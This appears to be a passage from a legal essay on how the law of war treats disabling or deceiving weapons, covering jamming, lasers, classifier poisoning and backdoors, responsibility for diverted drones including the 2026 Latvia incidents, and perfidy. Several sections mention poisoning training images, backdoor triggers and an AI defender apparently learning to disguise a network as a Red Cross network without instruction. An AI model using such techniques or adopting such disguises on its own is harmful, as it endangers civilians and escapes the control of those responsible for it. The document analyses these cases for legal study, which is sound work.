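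Lawyers dispute even this shorter list. According to *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024), the Pentagon's Law of War Manual lets forces direct cyber operations that fall short of an attack at civilian objects if military necessity requires it. Some lawyers also argue that the duty of constant care binds only attackers, because it appears in an article titled "Precautions in attack".

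### From violent means to violent effects

Article 49 requires violence, but the violence can lie in an act's effects. Lawyers agree that releasing a chemical or biological agent is an attack even though it involves no physical force, as *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) points out. A radio signal or a line of code is not violent in itself, but by the same reasoning it could be an attack if its effects are violent.

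The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by international legal experts that binds no state, treats a cyber operation as an attack if it is reasonably expected to kill or injure people or damage objects. Indirect effects can count too. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of state positions kept by a NATO-accredited centre in Tallinn, gives the example of a cyber operation that cuts off a hospital's electricity and kills patients in intensive care. Israel has one of the narrowest views of damage, but it accepts that shutting off the power at a military airfield may be an attack if an aircraft is expected to crash as a result.

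Jamming a drone's receiver doesn't damage the receiver, but it may bring the drone down. Articles of War's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (2026) therefore argues that jamming attack drones is an attack if the jamming side can expect some of them to crash. Jamming a radio broadcast is not an attack, because nobody expects it to cause physical harm. Other lawyers disagree about whether jamming that only deflects a weapon is an attack, and this dispute also affects who is responsible for what the weapon hits.

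If a crash is expected, there is a strong case for calling the interference an attack, even if damage is defined narrowly. Whether loss of function counts as damage matters most when the weapon survives because it returns to base, lands, hovers or never leaves its launcher.

### How much loss of function is damage?

The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether equipment that merely stops working counts as damaged. Schmitt, who edited the manual, reports that a majority treated loss of function as damage if restoring it requires new physical components. Some also included cases where the owner must reinstall the operating system or specialised data. Others thought it enough that the system no longer works as designed, whatever the cause.

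States are divided along similar lines. Israel requires more than trivial physical damage, and Denmark's military manual excludes temporary inoperability. France rejects the physical test and treats an operation as an attack if the targeted system no longer provides its service. If the effect is temporary or reversible, the operation counts only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, such as by replacing a part or reinstalling a network. Costa Rica goes further and counts any disabling of a system as damage, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not".

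The United States has not settled on a test. Its manual treats reversible or temporary effects as signs that an operation is not an attack. Gisel and colleagues object that US documents do not specify how long "temporary" is, or whether an effect counts as reversible if the victim has to repair it. They add that an operation is normally still an attack even if its effects can be repaired. For example, bombing a bridge is an attack even if engineers can soon mend it.

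The ICRC holds that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whatever the method. It argues partly from Article 52(2), which defines military objectives in part by the advantage gained from their "destruction, capture or neutralization". If attacks always had to destroy something, "neutralization" would be superfluous. This isn't conclusive, because the list also includes capture, which an army can sometimes achieve without violence. The ICRC's argument from the purpose of the law is stronger. If "attack" were read narrowly, a party could shut down a civilian banking or electricity network without following the rules on attacks. This argument has less force for a weapon's sensor, because it rests on the need to protect civilian networks.

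Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found 24 states whose published positions on cyber operations mention the concept of attack. They classed 12 as taking a broad view of it and six as taking a narrow one; the other six had not committed to either. The classification involves some guesswork. New Zealand wrote in 2020 that damage includes loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic classed this as narrow, but CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that don't require physical damage. New Zealand has since issued another position, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025).

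Almost all of these statements concern cyber operations. Extending them to jammers and lasers is reasonable because Article 49 does not distinguish between means, but some states might object. Israel, for example, lists "certain types of electronic warfare" among practices that have never counted as attacks.

### Four ways to disable a weapon

The table applies three of these tests to a weapon that stops working but does not crash or hurt anyone.

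| Act | Physical damage only (Israel, Denmark) | Owner must act to restore it (France) | Any disabling (Costa Rica) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary jamming | No | No | Yes, if read literally |
| Burning out a camera with a laser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wiping the weapon's software | Not without physical damage | Yes | Yes |
| Degrading its classifier | No | Probably, if the model stops doing its job | Depends on how much function is lost |

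A jammed receiver works again once the noise stops. Costa Rica's wording seems to cover jamming anyway, but the ICRC, which also takes a broad view, accepts that jamming radio or television has traditionally not been considered an attack. One way to reconcile these positions is to distinguish between blocking a signal and changing the equipment that receives it. Some cases would still fall in between, such as jamming that makes a drone's software freeze until somebody restarts it. The result under the French test would then depend on whether a restart counts as restoring the system.

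Burning out a camera is the clearest case of an attack, because the owner has to replace the sensor. Israel might consider a few dead pixels in a corner of the picture too trivial to count as an attack. Dazzling a camera with a laser is closer to jamming if the effect ends when the laser is switched off.

The tests give the most sharply different results for wiping software. Hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, an operation used wiping software against modems on a network run by the American satellite company Viasat. Bobenrieth and Watts write that the operation disabled and destroyed the modems. Viasat reported that a factory reset could restore them, but it still shipped tens of thousands of replacements. Israel's position is that damage is a technical fact and doesn't depend on how the other side chooses to respond, so on that view, if a reset was enough, the replacements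 don't prove physical damage. On the Tallinn majority's test, wiping a drone would be an attack if the drone then needed a new computer, but not if a technician could reload the software from a laptop.

A classifier is harder to assess because it can get worse without stopping. Suppose the interfering side alters the classifier's weights stored in a weapon, and the share of vehicles it identifies correctly falls from 95% to 80%. The owner has to load a clean copy, but the weapon still works, though less accurately. None of the positions described here specifies how much accuracy must be lost for the interference to count as an attack. A backdoor is harder still to assess, since the classifier works normally until the trigger appears.

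A pattern painted on a tank should not count as disabling the classifier, because it leaves the classifier unchanged and able to work as before on the next vehicle. If fooling the classifier were an attack, ordinary camouflage would be one too.

### Why an attack on a weapon is usually lawful

An enemy weapon is a military objective by its nature, so the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect it. A crew that burns out an enemy drone's camera over an empty field has probably carried out an attack, but that classification makes almost no difference because the attack is lawful and there is no civilian harm to weigh.

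An attacker's duty to keep civilian harm low can require disabling a target rather than blowing it up. Gisel and colleagues give the example of an underground command bunker that shares its electricity supply with civilians. A cyber operation might switch off only the part of the network that serves the bunker. If this is feasible, the law requires the attacker to choose it over bombing the supply.

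Whether interference counts as an attack matters more over a town. If the interfering side expects its operation to kill people on the ground, it is generally an attack even on the narrow view, because harm to bystanders counts as well as harm to the target. The dispute over loss of function therefore changes the result mainly when the effects on civilians are also non-physical, as when jamming a drone's radio link also disables a civilian phone network.

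Classifying the disabling of a sensor as an attack gives civilians little protection by itself. Proportionality weighs only civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. If a lawyer counts a disabled drone as damaged but not a disabled civilian phone network, the rule applies but there is no civilian damage to weigh against the military advantage. A broad reading of "damage" helps civilians only if it also covers their equipment. Ireland's position does, because it includes civilian networks that an operation is expected to disable incidentally.

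If disabling a sensor is not an attack, an older rule may apply. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid a party to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Bobenrieth and Watts suggest that temporarily locking an enemy out of its own systems could count as seizure, although the US manual does not settle this. An army could easily justify such a lockout for a weapon that was about to strike, but less easily for a company's server.

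### Lasers aimed at cameras

A separate treaty, Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if this is only one of their combat functions. The ban protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary corrective lenses. The United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine are all parties.

The ban does not cover blinding as a side effect of a legitimate military use of lasers, and the Protocol expressly counts use against optical equipment as legitimate. A laser built to burn out drone cameras is therefore lawful, even if its beam could also blind a person who looked into it.

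Article 2 nevertheless requires the parties to take all feasible precautions against causing permanent blindness, whether or not the laser's use is an attack. A crew firing at a drone must therefore consider the pilots of any aircraft behind it and, if the drone is flying low, people farther along the beam. Deliberately aiming a permitted laser at soldiers' eyes would be very hard to reconcile with this duty. Aiming at an uncrewed drone's camera cannot blind someone looking through the lens, as aiming at a tank's direct-view gunsight could.

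### Interference with civil aircraft and ships

Jamming and spoofing do little damage to a satellite navigation system itself, as Inside GNSS notes, but they can severely affect the infrastructure that depends on it. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, requires member states to operate radio stations without causing harmful interference to one another's services. The definition covers anything that endangers radio navigation.

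The same treaty leaves states "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", but requires these installations to follow the rules on preventing harmful interference "so far as possible". An army that jams satellite navigation to protect a city can invoke the exemption and argue that a weaker signal would not have stopped the drones. Lawyers also debate whether telecommunications law still applies between warring states. A neutral country whose aircraft lose their navigation signals has a stronger complaint, but the ITU cannot punish the state responsible.

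*Targeting a Satellite* (Simonen, 2026) describes almost daily interference around the Baltic Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, affecting Gdańsk airport, shipping lanes, and Estonian and Finnish airspace. Governments in the region told the International Civil Aviation Organization that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data company Windward counted roughly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf. Most of the affected flights and ships were not close to an accident.

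The interference may not be aimed at civilians. Simonen links the increase in interference in northern Norway since late 2024 to Ukrainian long-range drone attacks on Russian bases in the nearby Kola peninsula, and reports the view that the interference around the Baltic is largely a side effect. If so, Russia is jamming weapons that it is entitled to stop. But IHL also protects the civilians of countries outside the war, so a risk to them still matters under it.

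Whether jamming counts as an attack depends on what harm the jamming side should expect. Airliners carry inertial navigation and can use ground beacons, so losing satellite navigation on one flight will rarely cause a crash, but the risk can add up over many flights. If, for illustration, interference gave each affected flight a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, the Baltic rate of early 2025, about 370,000 affected flights a year, would imply roughly one crash every three years. A commander would then expect deaths eventually when considering the whole campaign, but no harm when considering each flight separately. Gisel and colleagues raise a similar question about repeated cyber operations whose temporary effects accumulate. The US position leaves that question unanswered.

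### Whether data is an object

If data is an "object" in the legal sense, deleting or altering a file damages an object and is therefore an attack, even if nothing happens outside the computer. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data is not an object. They relied on the ordinary meaning of the word and on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, which describes objects as visible and tangible. Gisel and colleagues reply that the commentary was distinguishing objects from aims or purposes, not physical things from digital ones. The ICRC also argues that civilian records should keep their protection when computer files replace paper versions.

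In the positions that Biggio and Kastelic examined, only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object under the law of war. Seven say it is, Israel and Denmark say it is not, and two want further study. France, one of the seven, holds that the principle of distinction protects "content data", such as bank and medical records.

Schmitt finds both answers to whether data is an "object" unsatisfactory. If data is never an object, an army could delete a country's tax records or bank accounts without this counting as an attack. If all data is an object, altering a civilian media outlet's files for propaganda becomes an unlawful attack, although armies have long tried to influence enemy populations. A compromise would protect only data essential to civilians, but Schmitt sees no legal basis for defining "object" by the severity of the consequences. He proposes instead that states adopt a policy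 of not interfering with essential civilian services, whether or not the law requires it.

Whether interference counts as an attack rarely matters for a model stored inside a weapon, since the weapon is a lawful target anyway. It matters more for training data that civilians also use. For example, an enemy might alter aerial photographs that an army uses to train its drones and a city uses to plan ambulance routes.

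If data is not an object under the law of war, corrupting it is an attack only if the party responsible should expect physical harm, such as the death of a patient whose ambulance takes a wrong road. Even if it is not an attack, that party would still have to take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects, and respect the special protection of medical services.

If data is an object, the photographs become a military objective only if they contribute effectively to military action and altering them offers a definite advantage. Gisel and colleagues apply this test to each separable part of a computer network. By the same logic, the enemy could alter pictures of military vehicles but not road pictures that the drones don't need. If the army already had a clean copy, altering the shared one might bring no advantage, and the photographs would remain civilian. Where an attack was allowed,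 the enemy would still have to weigh the damage to the city's data against the military gain.

Biggio and Kastelic discuss a similar case, in which wiping software deletes data in a military and a civilian data centre without causing physical damage. The rules on attacks do not apply on the narrow view, but they do on the broad view, which makes software that spreads uncontrollably through both kinds of data unlawful because it is indiscriminate. Poisoned pictures could raise the same problem, because anyone may download and copy them, and whoever altered them cannot recall the copies.

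One form of poisoning is difficult to classify even on the broad view, because it is hard to say which object it damages. Carlini and colleagues described how someone could buy expired web addresses from a public image list and put up different pictures. The buyer deletes nothing and alters no one else's files, but every model later trained on those pictures may be worse.

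## Who is responsible when a misled weapon hits the wrong target

Blame matters much more when interference makes a working drone strike the wrong place than when jamming brings one down in an empty field. One side launched the drone and the other caused its error, so if civilians die, each can call the other the attacker. Kwik fears that both would then deny responsibility. He is even more concerned about the time before the strike, when both sides may fail to take an attacker's precautions because neither is sure whose job they are.

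Responsibility is easy to assign in some cases. Kwik thinks that if a tank crew obeyed a false radio order to fire on its own side, and the shell also killed people at a market, we would blame the crew for believing the order. A hacker who seizes a drone and fires it is also clearly the attacker. Responsibility is harder to assign when a painted pattern or a false radar echo misleads a drone, because the drone has no crew to question the mistake and the side that launched it may not be able to notice the deception in time.

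### Responsibility in proportion to control

The most direct rule on the subject is Rule 45 of the *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Dinstein and Dahl, 2020), which presents the conclusions of a group of 15 legal experts and does not bind states. Under Rule 45, a person who "wrests control" of a remotely piloted or autonomous weapon becomes responsible for its later use "in accordance with the degree and the duration of the control exercised". If that person acts for a state, the state is responsible too.

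The commentary to Rule 45 also deals with a hacker who does not gain complete control but interferes with the way the enemy operates the weapon:

- If he knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon fire at a target, or a category of targets, of his choice, he is responsible for the consequences.
- He is also responsible if he intends the weapon to strike civilians or other protected people and objects, or to strike indiscriminately.
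- If his operation foreseeably makes the enemy's attacks indiscriminate, it will probably conflict with Articles 57(1) and 58(c) of Additional Protocol I. Article 57(1) contains the duty of constant care, and Article 58(c) requires a party to protect civilians under its own control from the dangers of military operations.

Kwik takes the last point to mean that the side that fielded the weapon is still the attacker when the hacker foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. If the drafters had thought the hacker was attacking, he argues, they would have cited the rules on indiscriminate attacks instead. The wording supports him, since it refers to "the adverse party's attack(s)". But the drafting is confusing, because the commentary places foreseeable harm "in the circumstances described" for intended harm, and anyone who intends the harm is already responsible.

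The whole group adopted the rules by consensus, but a smaller drafting committee took sole responsibility for the commentary. The commentary's distinction between intended and merely foreseeable harm therefore has less support than Rule 45 itself. Both the rule and the commentary concern hackers, so Kwik applies the commentary only by analogy to tricks that involve no hacking, such as painting a pattern on a roof.

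### Turning a weapon away

William Boothby, a retired air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, uses the fencing term "parry" for interference that turns violence away from its intended target. In a passage that Kwik quotes, he explains that a defender who parries is "not taking over directional control of the munition" to use it as his own weapon. The side that launched the weapon therefore remains the attacker.

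Boothby returned to the subject in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). If a state takes complete control of an enemy weapon and uses it to harm the enemy, he sees a strong argument that the state has become the attacker. If it deflects the weapon without directing it at anything in particular, he finds it difficult to call the deflection an attack. He accepts that many cases lie between the two and describes his remarks as preliminary.

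Lawyers have long accepted some kinds of deception as a way to deflect attacks. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare lists false electronic, optical and acoustic signals among lawful ruses. By the same reasoning, if a ruse makes a bomb miss, the bombing still counts as an attack by the side that dropped it.

The idea is less persuasive when the defender knows exactly where the weapon will go. Suppose a jamming crew turns a missile away from its own headquarters, knowing that a hospital lies on the new path. The crew has not aimed at the hospital and would be glad if the missile missed it. On a strict reading this is still a parry, although the crew can predict the result as well as if it had chosen the hospital as a target.

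### Foreseeable harm

Kwik bases his own model on what harm the interfering side could foresee. He sorts interference by its aim and infers from that aim what that side must have wanted, known or risked.

If the interfering side wants the weapon to fire on the forces that launched it, it is conducting an attack because it intends violence. The attack is lawful in principle because those forces are military objectives. But the interfering side still has to verify the targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and reduce that harm where feasible, for example by triggering the error only when few civilians are near.

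A side that interferes with a weapon to make it fire on civilians is attacking them, and the people responsible may be guilty of a war crime. Kwik imagines someone at a market handing out bags with a hidden pattern that makes a defensive gun turret fire briefly on villagers. The outcry might force the turret's owner to withdraw its whole fleet of turrets, which gives a weaker party a motive for such an attack.

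The interfering side may also want the weapon to waste its shots, without caring whether they hit a bus or a tree. Kwik calls this an "agnostic" false positive. In his model, that side is still conducting an attack if it can foresee that some of the shots will kill people or destroy property, whether military or civilian.

Random loss of accuracy is harder to judge. The interfering side may only want to make the weapon so unreliable that the enemy stops using it, and often can't predict which errors will follow. Kwik therefore decides case by case. In one of his examples, a weapon protects convoys by firing at ambushers, and anyone who makes it less accurate in city streets can expect it to shoot some civilians.

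Interference that causes a false negative usually makes violence less likely, so Kwik finds it hard to call such interference an attack. Some lawyers would call it one if it seriously weakened the enemy's military capacity. Even then, the interfering side would have to do little to meet an attacker's duty to take precautions, because the weapon fires less often.

Suppose someone poisons a model so that it fires too readily, a month before its owner plans to use the weapon. The harm depends on where and how the owner uses it, which Kwik considers too uncertain for the harm to count as foreseeable. The poisoner may breach the duty of constant care but can't sensibly assess proportionality for a strike that nobody has planned. A backdoor is the form of interference most likely to count as an attack, because whoever displays the trigger largely controls when and how the weapon fails.

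Kwik disagrees with the Oslo commentary about cases where the interfering side foresees but does not intend that the weapon will become indiscriminate. He treats the interfering side as the attacker, because even a careful side using the weapon often can't detect a hidden pattern before it takes effect. If only the side using the weapon had an attacker's duties, the side able to fulfil them would often not have to.

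This reasoning works well for a backdoor but poorly for a plywood tank, which any army should expect. Harm can be equally foreseeable in both cases. If foreseeable harm is enough to make a deception an attack, then placing a plywood tank beside a market is also an attack, even though Additional Protocol I lists decoys as an example of lawful ruses. Kwik limits his model to methods designed against AI, but nothing in the foreseeability test justifies that limit.

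### False tanks beside a market

Suppose one side holds a town and defends it with a swarm of 20 radar-guided drones, which attack anything their software classifies as a tank. Ten enemy tanks advance on the town. A crew travelling with them switches on a transmitter that creates false radar echoes, and the drones detect what appears to be a second column 300 metres to the left, in a market. Eight drones dive into the market and kill 30 people.

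If the crew wanted only to save its tanks and didn't care what else the drones hit, this is a parry under Boothby's approach, and the side that fielded the drones remains the attacker. The result is probably the same under the Oslo commentary, though the crew may have failed to take constant care. Under Kwik's model the crew is an attacker, because false tanks in a town will foreseeably draw fire onto civilians.

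The answers change with what the crew knew or wanted:

| The crew's state of mind | Oslo commentary | Boothby's parry | Kwik's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the drones to hit the market | Crew responsible | Crew probably the attacker | Crew is attacking civilians |
| Knew the market was full, but wanted only to save the tanks | Crew responsible if placing the echoes there counts as choosing the market | Probably a parry | Crew is the attacker |
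| Knew only that the drones would strike somewhere in the town | Probably a breach of constant care | Parry | Crew is the attacker if harm was foreseeable |
| Reasonably believed that the area was an empty field | Crew not responsible | Parry | Crew probably not the attacker |

The theories differ most over a crew that knows the market is full but does not want to harm anyone there. In practice, the difference may be smaller than it appears in the table, because even when the crew is not attacking, it must still take constant care and meet the other general duties. Kwik accepts that these duties forbid interference that will obviously send a weapon rampaging through a crowded street.

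Suppose there is an empty field 300 metres to the right of the column. If the crew is attacking, the rules on precautions require it to put the false tanks there if that is feasible. The duty of constant care probably requires the same, since the change has no disadvantage for the crew. Whether the crew counts as an attacker matters when there is no harmless direction. If it does, it would have to weigh the expected deaths against the advantage of saving ten tanks, and leave the transmitter off if the deaths would be excessive. If it does not, the rule on proportionality does not apply.

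### Redirected missiles

Calling the crew an attacker is a problem even when it chooses an empty field for the weapon to hit, because an attack needs a military objective and an empty field is not one. This problem arises in CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, in a series of hypothetical cases in which State A fires missiles at State B.

In one case, State A learns while its missile is in flight that the target is a family home, and steers the missile into an empty car park. Most people would think this was right, and the law does require A to call off the strike. But CCDCOE concludes that the change of course is also a new attack, and that A appears to have unlawfully attacked a civilian object, the car park. Other lawyers avoid this result by treating the change of course as part of the original attack or as its cancellation. CCDCOE rejects both views, partly because the first would also excuse an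 attacker who steered toward a more crowded place. It suggests looking instead for a legal defence or a narrower definition of a civilian object.

For a defender who deceives enemy drones, a simpler approach may be to treat the drones as the object of the attack, since the aim is to make the enemy waste them, and anything they hit as incidental harm. A drone is a military objective, and damage to a field would hardly ever be excessive, though harm to a market full of people could be. This reading keeps the duty to protect civilians without outlawing the safest deflection, but it requires accepting that tricking a drone into exploding is violence against it.

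In another case, State B hacks a missile that it expects to kill its own civilians and sends it back into a civilian neighbourhood in State A. This is an unlawful attack. B can't justify it by its duty to protect its own people, because Article 58 requires only feasible measures, and a measure that breaks another rule of law is not feasible in the required sense. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) proposes resolving the conflict through this reading of "feasible", and CCDCOE takes the same approach.

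The result changes when the victims are the defender's own civilians. In a third case, States A and B struggle for control of a missile, and it crashes in a neighbourhood in State B. Investigators can't tell who controlled it in the last moments. The Oslo commentary warns that responsibility in such a struggle "may be impossible to attribute to either of them". CCDCOE concludes that State A's launch was an attack but State B's hacking was not, because Article 49 covers only violence "against the adversary" and the neighbourhood was B's own.

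This exception could matter more than the disagreement between Boothby and Kwik, because armies often jam and deceive weapons above their own territory. If the town with the market belonged to the interfering side and the fielding side were invading, the false tanks would not be an attack on the people in the market, however many of them died. They might still be an attack on the drones. In that case, the deaths in the market could count as incidental harm, because the wording of the proportionality rule does not restrict such harm to the enemy's civilians.

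Other duties protect a state's own people. Article 58(c) would oblige the crew to do what is feasible to keep them out of danger. CCDCOE thinks this could include diverting a weapon in flight, as well as older measures such as building shelters. The duty of constant care and the human right to life also apply. CCDCOE argues that a state that hacks a missile without being sure it can control it afterwards can't claim the danger was unforeseeable. A state that turned a missile from a crowded district toward an almost empty one would have a much better case, even if someone there died.

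Britain faced this kind of choice in the Second World War, when, according to Kwik, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain presumably wanted to draw the bombs away from their intended targets. Boothby's approach would class this as a parry. Under Kwik's model it appears to be an agnostic false positive, but on CCDCOE's reading of Article 49 it was not an attack by Britain, because the homes were British.

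In CCDCOE's last case, State A relies on poor intelligence and aims a missile at a civilian neighbourhood that it believes is a military target. State B makes the same mistake about where the missile is heading and redirects it slightly, into the same neighbourhood, so that it can accuse A of a war crime. CCDCOE finds that B violated its own people's right to life, while A may escape responsibility for its poor precautions because the harm its mistake would have caused never happened.

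The reasoning about A depends on a doubtful premise, that careless targeting breaks the rule on precautions only if it leads to harm. CCDCOE finds hints of this view in state practice and legal writing but does not treat it as settled. If it is right, an army that checks its targets badly can avoid breaking the rule because an enemy interfered. It would be more sensible to judge A's precautions by what A did before the launch, and to judge separately who caused the deaths.

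### Drones that came down in Latvia

On 7 May 2026, Ukrainian drones flew into Latvia from Russian airspace. One exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reported damage to four empty tanks and no injuries. According to the legal website Just Security, a second drone crashed in a field and a third flew in and out.

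Three days later Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and called the incident "the result of Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones" from targets in Russia. Latvia had already formally protested to Russia. Drones had hit all three Baltic states earlier in the year, and one had struck a power station chimney. On 8 June Latvia's military shot down another drone and again blamed Russian electronic warfare, as CBS News reported in *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*.

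These drones may not have been autonomous weapons, since a long-range drone can simply fly to stored coordinates, but the problem of responsibility is the same. Höller calls Sybiha's statement the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia deliberately reroutes drones toward Europe. But the words he quotes support only the narrower claim that Russia deliberately turned the drones away from their targets. They don't show that Russia chose Latvia, let alone a fuel depot, and they come from the government whose drones did the damage.

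If Russia jammed or spoofed the drones only to protect its own territory, this was a parry, and in Boothby's view Ukraine remained the attacker. If Russia fed them false positions that led them to the depot, Russia would be responsible under all three approaches. A drone that drifts off course is unlikely to hit a fuel depot by chance, so Russia may have steered it there. But the drone's software may also have been searching for fuel tanks and found some in the wrong country.

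The earlier incidents matter under Kwik's model. After the crashes in March, the Russian operators had reason to expect that more diverted drones would cross the border. So did Ukrainian planners. Where feasible, they could have chosen routes farther from Latvia or programmed the drones to abort when their navigation readings disagreed. Repeated accidents make later harm more foreseeable to both sides, so foreseeability alone can't decide which is mainly responsible.

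Latvia belongs to neither side, which creates a gap in the definition of attack. If the phrase "against the adversary" in that definition excludes a state's own civilians, it might also exclude a third country, so even a deliberate diversion might fall outside the rules on attacks. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force between states would then become the more important rule. In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks, without answering, whether the state that fired a deflected missile, the state that deflected it or both would breach this ban, and whether it matters if either knew where the missile would land.

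### Proving what the interfering side knew

Boothby admits that an interfering side's intent is likely to be hard to establish. Kwik accepts that the evidence may be missing, secret or deliberately hidden. For example, a soldier can take down a patterned banner as soon as it has misled a weapon.

Technical evidence can help show whether whoever interfered with a weapon intended the outcome. Kwik argues that a backdoor gives so much control over the time and type of error that whoever used it almost certainly wanted the result. Navigation logs might also help show intent when drones are diverted. Gaps in a log would suggest jamming, which is consistent with an attempt to deflect the attack. If the logs of several drones showed false tracks that steered them all to one depot, the strike on it would be hard to explain as an accident.

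Kwik expects that only the fielding side will be able to analyse what went wrong, and urges it to keep proper records. This may be too optimistic for a weapon that explodes far from home, because the wreckage may land in enemy territory or a third country. Neither the fielding side nor the interfering side has much reason to publish evidence against itself.

It is easier to prove that a crew could have foreseen harm than that it wanted harm. An investigator can establish that the market was on the crew's map and open at that hour without learning what the crew hoped would happen. This is an advantage of Kwik's model over the parry, but only if the test is what a reasonable crew would have expected. Kwik borrows categories such as "knowingly" and "recklessly" from criminal law, and applying them again requires working out what the crew was thinking. CCDCOE largely avoids this problem by defining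 an attack in terms of reasonably expected harm.

Kwik also replies that his model is mainly for people who want to obey the law. A commander deciding whether to switch on a transmitter knows his own intentions and needs to know which duties follow from them.

### Burdening defenders and sharing responsibility

Calling the defender the attacker can seem unfair, because the drones were coming at the column and the crew may have had seconds to react. If every deflection required a careful assessment of civilian harm, an enemy could gain by sending its drones over crowded streets.

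Article 49's definition of attack expressly includes violence in defence. A gun crew that fires at a drone over a town already has to consider where the wreckage may fall. On the Articles of War view of jamming, a crew that jams the drone and expects the same crash has the same duty. The law requires only feasible precautions. A crew with ten seconds to act can do less than a team that has spent a week planning its spoofing, and a fixed jamming station can work out in advance which directions are safe.

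Defenders sometimes hold back to protect civilians, and this can hurt them politically. Latvian officials first said they had not shot down the drones in May because they couldn't guarantee the safety of people and infrastructure. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then reversed this position and said drones must be shot down. He resigned within days, after the prime minister said he had lost her trust and the public's.

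The dispute over which side is the attacker also becomes less sharp if both can be. CCDCOE treats a launch and a later redirection as separate acts, each of which can be an attack. In the market case, the fielding side could be responsible for releasing drones it had reason to think unreliable, and the crew for placing false tanks beside the stalls. Kwik describes one party as having the main responsibility, but he too insists that the other side keeps its duties, and that one side's breach does not release its opponent. He limits the fielding side's responsibility to interference it could have foreseen and identified.

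Responsibility can also be divided within each side. Under Rule 44 of the Oslo Manual, everyone involved in an operation with an autonomous weapon has duties that match their role. For remotely piloted aircraft, Dinstein and Dahl list the commander, the operator and the people who prepared the software, loaded the mission data or gave legal advice. They expect negligence to lead mostly to military discipline, while gross negligence, recklessness or intent may be criminal.

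A criminal court has to identify an individual who committed the crime, which is harder when both sides use automated systems. Boothby imagines a case in which an automated defence interferes with a weapon that selects its own target, causing it to attack civilians whom nobody on either side chose. He asks whether international criminal law could sensibly apply to such a case, even if all the evidence were available.

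## Whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy

A misled weapon can also get people killed by holding its fire. Suppose a drone guarding a camp lets a column of vehicles pass because its software classifies them as ambulances, and soldiers in the vehicles then open fire on the camp. Fooling a human sentry this way would be perfidy, but lawyers disagree about whether fooling only the drone would be.

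### What Article 37 requires

Article 37(1) of Additional Protocol I bans perfidy, which it defines as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary to lead him to believe" that the law protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, "with intent to betray that confidence". CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* divides the rule into four conditions, all of which an act must meet.

To be perfidy, the deception must concern a protection that IHL grants, such as that of civilians, medical units or soldiers who surrender. In a hypothetical case in CCDCOE's *Scenario 15*, State A hacks State B's digital map of the battlefield and swaps the symbols for the two armies. B's pilots mistake A's troops for their own and suspend an air strike, and A's artillery then kills B's soldiers. This is not perfidy, because IHL does not protect an army from its own side's fire. By the same reasoning, a false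 signal that makes a drone classify an enemy tank as friendly isn't perfidy, though separate rules limit the use of enemy symbols.

The act must also invite the adversary's confidence in that protection. The Protocol's examples, several of which require no emblem, are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a flag of truce, to be wounded or sick, to be a civilian, or to belong to the United Nations or a neutral state.

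Perfidy requires that whoever invites an adversary's confidence intends to betray it. This may be hard to apply to software that learns by trial and error. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, describes a program that defends a military network. The program might learn from past data that hackers attack the Red Cross less often, and disguise the network as a Red Cross network without any instruction. If nobody planned or foresaw the disguise, nobody had the required intent.

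Finally, the deception must lead to death, injury or, under the Protocol, capture. Soldiers who raise a flag of truce only to delay the enemy misuse the flag, which is unlawful in itself, but they don't break Article 37. The ICRC's commentary says that a failed attempt to kill, injure or capture by perfidy also breaks the article, while the Tallinn Manual's experts could not agree on this.

The person deceived and the person killed can be different people. In an example from the Tallinn Manual, a unit sends an email offering to surrender at a certain place and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept. The email is perfidious even if none of those soldiers knew about it, because it deceived whoever sent them.

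### Hiding versus claiming protection

Camouflage is a lawful ruse because it does not invite the enemy to believe anything about legal protection. A soldier may blend into a forest or a city wall, but may not dress as a civilian and hide in a crowd in order to kill.

Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis (2015), in *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict*, apply this distinction to machines that imitate animals. In 2014 the US Navy tested GhostSwimmer, an underwater drone about five feet long that looks like a fish and swims by moving its tail. An enemy who notices it may leave it alone because fish are harmless, but the law of war gives fish no special status. Henderson and colleagues therefore consider the disguise closer to camouflage than to perfidy. They ask whether the deceiver deliberately invited confidence in a protected status or merely took advantage of the enemy's failure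 to observe.

Kwik compares two fabric patterns that both make a weapon hold its fire. One stops the weapon's recognition software from detecting soldiers, and the other makes the software label them "civilian". He thinks the first is arguably camouflage, and raises the possibility that the second is a modern form of perfidy.

### A medical convoy without medics

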